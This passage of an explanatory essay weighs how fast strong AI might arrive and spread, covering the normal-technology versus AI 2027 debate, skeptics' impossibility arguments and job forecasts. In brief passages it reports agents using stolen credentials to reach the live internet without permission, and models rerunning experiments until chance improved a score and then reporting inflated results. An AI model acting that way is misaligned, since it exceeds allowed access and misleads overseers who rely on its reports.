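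Products can also fail after they pass their tests. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognized. Hospitals need time to catch mistakes like this, and regulators often require them to take that time.

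Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 examples of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. This is evidence of slow adoption, though from an area where we should expect adoption to be slowest. The examples may also overstate the delay, since a court has no reason to switch to a newer method that predicts no better.

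Developers face delays of their own wherever AI has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies could gather more driving data only after making the cars safe enough for more roads. Training data also lacks much of what an office worker knows. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds trade secrets to the unwritten habits that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. A new employee picks up those habits, the "how we do things here," in the first few months.

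Even where people have adopted AI, many use it lightly. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching 20 percent of adults three years after the first mass-market models. But a computer cost a lot of money and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, so the two rates are hard to compare.

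### How electricity reached the factory

The main precedent for a long delay is electrification. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric generators. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to the newsletter Faster, Please! The gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics.

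Factory owners had practical reasons to delay switching to electric power. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts determined where each machine stood. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the belts and the building, and gained little. The big gains came when engineers laid out factories around the flow of production. Managers then had to work out new ways to organize the work, one industry at a time. Workers gained autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained them.

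The delay for AI need not be the same length. In *COMPUTER AND DYNAMO*, David stressed that a long time-frame is needed, but also that each transition depends on its own circumstances. He later defended the comparison between electricity and computers against skeptics who thought the two had little in common.

AI has some advantages over electricity. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, whereas a factory owner in 1900 needed a power supply and often a new building. But a motor did the same thing every day, and a factory manager could see what it did. AI systems make rare and strange mistakes, so firms need time to learn where they can trust these systems.

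### Why there may be no moment of arrival

In *AGI is not a milestone*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists knew exactly when they had succeeded, because the bomb exploded. It also had immediate effects, helping to end a war and reordering world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no agreement on the day AGI arrives, and they expect hospitals and accounting firms to have the same staff and routines the morning after a company announces it.

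This view leads Narayanan and Kapoor to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, as it might if AGI were like the nuclear bomb. AI methods spread quickly between countries, and in 2025 the pair put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They thought America's real advantage lay in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training. Here they rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. As Sarma and colleagues summarize his argument, power in past technological revolutions shifted toward the country that built the institutions to spread a technology through its economy, whether or not that country had pioneered it.

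If Ding is right, the planner's technical colleges may matter more to the country's position than a few months' lead at an AI company. But Ding's argument is about economic strength that countries build over decades. It is a poor guide to a sudden cyberattack, where a lead of a few months could be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

In their other main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which is how well a system performs the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change the world. They criticize Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for combining the two in his definition of "powerful AI". That definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if someone gives it a budget and a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think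 people can keep withholding such resources however capable AI becomes, because poorly supervised AI makes damaging errors and regulators can punish firms that use it.

This distinction shows that power doesn't follow automatically from capability, but people may still fail to keep capable systems from gaining power. The 1,200 agents in Suleyman's account used stolen credentials to enter the live internet without permission. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that competition may push firms to grant permissions they would rather withhold.

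Slow adoption does not protect against criminals either. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. They expect society to manage that risk by strengthening its defenses. Their case for gradual change is therefore much stronger for jobs and growth than for cyberattacks or engineered viruses.

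"AI as Normal Technology" makes a prediction that matters to planners deciding what to teach. It predicts that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers moved from manual labor to monitoring machines. Anyone who has commissioned software knows how hard it is to say exactly what you want. But the prediction assumes that AI won't surpass people at writing specifications and checking results, and strong AI would surpass them at both.

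### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

Scott Alexander and co-authors replied to the normal-technology essay in 2025 on the AI Futures Project's blog. They described a recent incident in which the social network X released what they called an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then named itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly and restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Alexander and his co-authors couldn't reconcile this with a world in which fear of small errors delays technology for decades.

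They argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

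Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide to their view, published on AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, that making AI available is different from diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

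The figures of 76 and 12 percent are so far apart that the surveys must have measured quite different things. Both figures are about two years old, and neither measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. On current evidence about doctors, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the number of users is not very informative.

Their example of thinking models supports their view less well. They note that use of those models rose dramatically once GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. OpenAI's redesign removed an obstacle that had lasted almost a year. Some delays that seem to come from slow human habits may instead come from faults in the software, which companies can fix quickly.

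Alexander and his co-authors also argue that their forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, rather than by everyone. AI companies face few rules and start using their own models immediately. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even recursive self-improvement inside AI companies would not remove the obstacles outside them. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone knows the harm this delay causes.

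A few fast adopters could be enough to produce dangerous weapons or much better AI, but they could not transform employment unless the rest of the economy adopted AI too. Alexander and his co-authors expect this wider adoption to happen because AI companies could use superintelligence to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

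Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign a factory and teach its workers a new routine. According to Sarma and colleagues, the main argument for rapid diffusion is that such systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own use.

How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital would need 20 years to reorganize itself around AI: six to work out new routines, four to train staff, and ten for trials, approvals and new equipment. If AI cuts the time needed for the first two tasks by 90%, the total falls to 11 years. A hospital that started in 2026 would finish in 2037 instead of 2046, well inside the planner's horizon. An accounting firm might need the same ten years for routines and training but only two for everything else, so its total would fall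 from 12 years to three.

Help from AI would thus save the most time in offices and much less in hospitals, where the remaining delays involve patients, regulators and buildings. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as their example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They complain that people usually stop the argument there, when they should go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting some tests in computer simulation. They founded a research organization, STABL, in November 2026 to study such bottlenecks.

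People can remove some of these obstacles whenever they decide to. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and public resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. More capable AI would not lift a ban by itself unless it was also very good at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their original essay that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, capable AI could shorten political delays too, and an important part of their case would fail.

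AI may also need less redesign than electricity did. Alexander and his co-authors note that it is general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. Offices already have a place for an assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents can serve as drop-in replacements for workers. That was reasonable for the agents available in 2025, but strong AI would be a drop-in replacement almost by definition.

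The electric motor was also a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, and it achieved little until engineers redesigned the factory. AI differs in its price. If it does a paralegal's work for a tenth of the pay, the law firm saves money on the first day without changing its offices or routines. The larger gains might still have to wait until someone rethinks how the firm works, so job losses could come well before the surge in productivity. David's account describes a 40-year delay in productivity gains, and the planner shouldn't assume that paralegals will keep their jobs for that long.

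Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle how fast strong AI would spread, because people have signed up for AI quickly but made only shallow use of it, which gives some support to predictions of both fast and slow adoption. We may not learn which obstacles can be overcome until much more capable systems encounter them in practice.

### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk in 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

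The essay defines *strong AGI* as AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do almost everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Workers who lose a task will probably be able to switch to another, and industries will hand over work gradually. Both camps also agree that if someone develops *and deploys* strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all.

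This second agreement is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, made a few months earlier, that no capability threshold would have sudden effects, because they treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the example of a medical researcher. Part of that job is running large experiments on people, which society won't let AI do on its own authority, so an AI system can't do the job no matter what it can do in a laboratory.

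On this definition, a company can't build strong AGI in secret and then release it, because the system has to learn from real workplaces, which have to change to use it. By the time it qualifies as strong AGI, most of the slow work of diffusion is over and society has already changed. If strong AGI appeared within ten years, diffusion would have been faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and they accept that their view would then have failed. They think a more gradual route to strong AGI might still fit their view, but they consider its endpoint too distant to plan for.

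This view is surely right that nobody can measure a machine's performance as a nurse without a hospital. It is less convincing about the ability to *learn* nursing. A hospital expects a newly hired graduate to pick up its routines within a few months, not to know them already. If an AI system could learn a new job as quickly as a good graduate, it would still need contact with the real world, but not decades of it. A company might be able to demonstrate that ability on a few dozen unfamiliar jobs before selling any copies of the system.

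Narayanan and Kapoor offer a possible answer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They doubt that any single breakthrough will let AI learn efficiently in every setting. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. If learning ability turns out to be this uneven, developers will have to repeat much of the work in each field. But this is a claim about the technology that future systems could prove wrong, and it doesn't follow from the definition of AGI.

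The agreement also settles less about the crux than it seems to, because it assumes that strong AGI has been widely deployed. Consider a system that passes every test its developers can set in the laboratory by 2035. The numbers below are invented, but they give both camps the same view of what happens after wide use:

| Chance of | AI 2027 camp | Normal-technology camp |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use within the decade, once a laboratory has such a system | 0.9 | 0.1 |
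| Transformation, given wide use | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Transformation, without wide use | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformation, on the news that a laboratory has such a system | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The joint essay shows that the two camps roughly agree on the second row. They still disagree about the first, so the same news from a laboratory would convince one camp that transformation was coming and leave the other largely unmoved. AI 2027 treats the feasibility of strong AI as the crux, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the crux is whether the world can absorb such AI quickly.

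They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, to 2075 or later. They accept that AI could eventually automate most of today's cognitive work, as machines have automated most physical work, but they think people would still have plenty to do controlling it.

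Neither camp treats strong AGI as a sharp threshold. In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point, especially if many years pass between AI that matches top people at most jobs and AI that does so at nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement one of STABL's main projects, although they still expected human and organizational change to set the pace.

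### The shared predictions for 2029

The camps agree about the next few years, so they made several predictions together. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 camp agreed "only barely". They wrote that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

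A result in mathematics already challenges the prediction about science. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one of two events that spooked many in the industry. The mathematician guided the approach for much of the way, so if new mathematics counts as new science, the prediction now depends on the word "independently".

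AI has done much worse at research that has no proof to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running its model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

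The agents started with sensible ideas and tested them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one experiment with a different model and software produced nearly all the same failures.

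Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on this study, which supports their own prediction, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But Epoch AI, a research group with no stake in either camp's forecast, got a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better model achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's improvement after adjustment for its slower training. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the inflated results.

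Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and both studies tested models that companies have since replaced. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though it called humans "still central" to AI development. Completing a task of a few hours is much easier than making a scientific discovery. The prediction was therefore holding for experimental research in December 2026, but its deadline was still more than two years away.

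The joint essay stated that, before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Later evidence has weakened this related claim. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan, with colleagues, criticized the announcement, partly because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. But they accepted that it added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The agents that failed as researchers had also kept working for six days.

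The camps expected AI to remain a tool partly because it lacked autonomy. Now that agents can work alone for days, either strong AGI is closer than the camps thought or this ability is a poor sign of it. The rejected papers support the second explanation, because those agents could work for long periods but had poor judgment. Firms could still give such agents long, well-defined jobs, so some work that the camps expected people to keep doing until strong AGI arrived may be automated earlier.

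Their best-known example is hard to use as a test. According to the joint essay, none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. By "reliably" they mean as reliably as a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send you to London by mistake. If AI books flights perfectly in 2029, nobody's prediction will have failed, because they said only that they wouldn't be very surprised if it couldn't.

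The prediction about science is a better test because the camps held it with different confidence. Suppose AI 2027 gave a 45 percent chance that AI would be discovering new science independently by early 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they fit "only barely" for the first camp and a much firmer view for the second. Someone evenly split between the camps should become 90 percent confident in the AI 2027 view if it happens, but only about 63 percent confident in the normal technology view if it doesn't.

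## The view that strong AI is out of reach, and what follows

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines could eventually do most of today's cognitive work, but some philosophers and scientists think that machines face a limit that more time won't remove, or at least one that nobody knows how to get past. Several of them also conclude that forecasts of mass unemployment are wrong. That conclusion needs a separate argument, and other skeptics who are equally doubtful about strong AI expect enormous upheaval.

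### Skills that nobody can write down as rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these forecasts with the programs of the time. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Pappus had already found a geometry program's proof about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle around the year 300, though one admirer of the program had claimed that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years.

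Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Programmers wrote rules, and he believed that rules leave out three abilities people rely on. The first, which he called fringe consciousness, is the vague sense a chess player has of where the trouble lies before examining any moves. The second is the ability to tell a problem's essential features from its accidental ones. The third is the ability to take the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence from its context without first listing the other meanings.

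Dreyfus's key premise was that digital computers could handle only what programmers could spell out in rules. The work of the home health aide on Nilsson's list is hard to spell out like this. One rule might be to call the doctor if the client hasn't touched her breakfast. But she may be fasting before a blood test, sulking, or expecting her daughter for an early lunch. Each exception needs a rule for recognizing when it applies, and that rule has exceptions too. A good aide usually just sees what is going on. Dreyfus concluded that further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an intelligent body from parts sufficiently like our own.

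The usual reply is that engineers no longer write the rules. As Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later explained, a rival school of AI had started from learning and statistics instead of problem solving and logic. Today's language models come from that school. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that the original objection does not apply to them, but argues instead that a neural network only calculates which parts of the context are relevant, whereas a person cares about them. That may be a real difference, but an employer would notice it only if it made the work worse.

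Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of 1965 but wrong about what it would take to improve on them, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that strong AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They start from the fact that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing environment. Their key premise is that nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does. They conclude that no program can match human intelligence, however fast the computer.

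Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state the formal core of this argument using the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking across all the cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round:

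(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

A single player who keeps betting can expect about as many wins as losses, and so loses about 5 percent a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners produce the average, so it is almost useless for predicting how an individual player will do.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. A learning system looks for the model with the smallest average error on its training examples. The statistical guarantee that this model will also do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Human behavior and its surroundings keep changing, so in their view the guarantee never applies.

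But a system without such a guarantee may still work. A nurse who trained in 1990 had no guarantee that her training would suit the hospitals of 2020, and many such nurses managed. A non-ergodic process can also be simple to analyse mathematically, as Peters's bet is with two lines of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are much less regular than the bet. Their case therefore rests on the premise that nobody will ever find good enough approximations for such systems, which is much harder to prove.

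The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) reviewed the book's first edition in the journal Dialectica and doubted that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Nobody reliably foresees a stock market crash, and our best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models. If people can get by with rough models, a machine should be able to as well. He also distinguished copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AI could have human-level intelligence without reproducing any particular person's brain.

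Landgrebe and Smith have since responded to the argument that computers can in principle simulate any physical system, including brains. They say the simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to upload a particular brain, but it doesn't answer Jonathan Simon's second objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, adds that people routinely build complex systems they don't understand. If so, complexity is a better reason to doubt that anyone can prove an AI safe than to doubt that anyone can build one.

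### Guessing at explanations

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a more modest claim in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Law & Liberty's *Artificial Unintelligence*, a review of the book, Larson accepts that strong AI may be possible and denies only that it is inevitable. He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided reasoning into three kinds and illustrated them with a bag of beans:

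- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- Induction: these beans are from the bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white, so they are from the bag.

Abduction is guessing at an explanation for what we observe. It is logically invalid, because the same observation could have a different explanation, but we need it every day. A home health aide uses it when she sees an untouched breakfast and suspects an infection. Larson's key premise is that machines can't do this until somebody has a theory of abduction, and a theory of when to use it, to program into them, and nobody has either.

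Richard and Daniel Susskind had already replied to this kind of premise. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though nobody had a theory of his judgment. Engineers have since built good translation software without a finished theory of how people understand language. Still, Larson has identified something that current systems do badly. When reviewers criticized the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, the agents mostly added caveats instead of looking for a better explanation. This supports Larson's doubts that strong AI is inevitable, but gives little reason to think the weakness is permanent.

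### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what they call a formal proof that building human-like AI from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic amount would be enough.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect flawless examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the ones that a person might show in situation s. The program must satisfy

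Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the description the situations need, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to do only a little better. The method also doesn't have to work every time.

The proof works by contradiction, starting from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives examples from an unknown source, with a promise that either a small program can predict them perfectly or no small program can do noticeably better than chance, and must decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve this problem too, because one could run it on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and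 see whether the best one beats chance. Since no fast solution to Hirahara's problem exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. They call any AI built in the next few decades at best a "decoy" for a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Hirahara's examples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people, whose behavior is highly structured. A method could learn well from people and fail on cryptography without producing a contradiction. The proof therefore needs the premise that human behavior is as hard to learn as the hardest of these sources, which van Rooij and colleagues don't establish.

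Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things computers already do. If you replace human behavior with the labels on ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same argument "proves" that no computer can learn to recognize the photographs, which computers have done since 2012. It would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behavior can't be learned, not that it can be.

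This reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands. A repaired proof would still concern machines that behave like people, and the kind of strong AI that matters to employers doesn't have to. A machine could prepare accounts in a way no accountant would, and make mistakes no accountant would make, as long as its accounts were at least as good as an accountant's.

None of these arguments justifies setting p, the chance that strong AI is feasible by 2045, close to zero. If the planner would put p at 0.5 if all of them failed, and allows a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds, p falls to 0.45. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution then falls from 0.45 to 0.415, and the chance of large job displacement from 0.65 to 0.645.

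### Strong and weak skeptics

Skeptics also disagree about whether anyone can forecast technology decades ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides them into weak and strong skeptics on this basis. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect less than the enthusiasts do. Fisher and Severini's main example is Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth that looks exponential usually flattens into an S-curve. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. He warned that this figure was only notional, and internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

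Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. Fisher and Severini put Daron Acemoglu in this group because he limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. The labels are easy to misread because a strong skeptic may think strong AI quite possible, while a weak skeptic may be nearly certain that it won't arrive this century.

For the planner, a weak skeptic is someone who assigns strong AI a low probability, p. A strong skeptic declines to assign one, and so can't promise that little will change by 2045. Landgrebe and Smith don't fit easily in either group. They are certain that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because they argue that complex systems like the mind can't be modeled. But a society is also a complex system, so by the same argument nobody can predict how an economy will respond to the machines that do get built.

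### From a limit on machines to a forecast about jobs

Some skeptics make such forecasts anyway. Gary Smith, an economist, and Jeffrey Funk, who writes about technology bubbles, argue in Mind Matters' *A World Without Work?* (2021) that computers don't know what words mean. They call this the fundamental reason AI "cannot replace any job that requires critical thinking, wisdom, or common sense". They expect AI to assist workers, as farm and office machines did for decades, and don't expect work to disappear soon.

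Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, have similar doubts but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future is extremely small and regard general AI as a major unsolved problem. But they call the threat to jobs "very real", cite estimates that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades, and describe the result as a major public policy crisis.

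If strong AI is impossible, p is zero and the planner's forecast is P(T given not S), the chance of the outcome in a world without it. In the invented example, that lowers the chance of industrial-scale change from 0.45 to 0.1, so skeptics have good reason to dismiss the largest forecasts. But the chance of large job displacement falls only from 0.65 to 0.6. To conclude that jobs are safe because strong AI is impossible, Smith and Funk must also assume that jobs depend on the abilities machines can't acquire.

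Even that may not protect many workers. Suppose ten accountants each spend a tenth of their time on judgments that no machine can ever make. If AI does everything else, one accountant can make all the judgments, and the other nine will have no work unless clients want far more accounting. Employers may also find ways to do without the judgments, as the online court did without speeches.

The economist Wim Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, also concluded that mass job losses were not imminent, but he relied less on the limits of machines. Although he thought that narrow AI was unlikely to lead to AGI, he treated AGI itself as an open question. Most of his reasons were economic: estimates of job losses depend heavily on their assumptions, automation tends to replace tasks rather than whole jobs, new jobs appear, and firms adopt AI slowly.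 None of these four reasons depends on a view about what machines will never do. His fifth reason, which events have since refuted, was that innovation in AI was slowing down, with some people expecting another "AI winter" of low funding and interest.

Some social effects happen because machines lack an ability. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2017 that AGI was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. She still expected AI to displace many professionals, and thought governments might have to consider a universal income. She was particularly worried about the use of computers as carers and companions for elderly people, where the harm comes from care homes using machines that can't really care. A machine might tell a grieving widow that it was sorry, but Boden thought the words would be meaningless. Someone with dementia might find them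 comforting, but at a cost to their dignity.

Joseph Weizenbaum had seen something similar decades earlier. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum set no upper limit on how intelligent computers could become, but he thought their intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He urged people not to give computers work such as counseling or judging, but feared they would do so anyway.

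Landgrebe and Smith are less pessimistic but also expect large changes. Astral Codex Ten quotes their prediction that narrow AI will enhance our technological surroundings "to an enormous extent". Van Rooij and colleagues argue that companies can replace workers with AI only by relying on a growing number of hidden, badly paid workers. If they are right, there might be as many jobs as before, but much worse ones.

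### What AI could do by late 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. The theorem is clearly important, so the machine Herbert Simon predicted now exists, or very nearly, 59 years later than he forecast. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove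 the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

On October 9, six weeks before Alpöge released the proof, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines would not be able to cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. The proof also bears on this prediction, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so no model could have memorized a proof. Landgrebe and Smith did have good reason to distrust many of the scores that AI companies publish. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had repeatedly failed on a popular programming test, and found that 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the test's answers from memory.

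Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore not a complex system in their sense. That answer would protect their claim about human intelligence as a whole, but not the prediction as they worded it. It would also weaken any reassurance about jobs, because much paid work has fairly fixed rules too, including programming, tax returns and a good deal of contract checking.

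Smith and Funk's examples became outdated sooner. In 2021 they wrote that AI could not say who was the American president in 1700, what number comes before 10,000, or whether orange juice mixed with milk would taste good with added salt. They also used Google Translate to translate a passage into Spanish and back, which turned "knows best" into "tastes better". Current chatbots answer such questions easily and translate such sentences well. Perhaps these systems now understand words, or perhaps the tasks never required understanding. Either way, arguing that AI lacks understanding no longer shows which jobs are safe from automation.

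Their conclusion about employment might still be right for other reasons, such as those Naudé gave. But the inference from "the machine doesn't understand" to "the machine can't do the work" has failed, at least for many tasks that consist of words and symbols.

### Work that allows no second attempt

A mathematician needs only one correct proof. Suppose a system finds one in 1 percent of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. After 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is

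1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996 percent

The Lean checker then picks out the proof that works, and the failures cost nothing but computing time. Now suppose a robot helps a frail client through the day, in 100 steps such as lifting her out of the bath and handing her the right pills. Even if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the chance of a day without a mistake is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent

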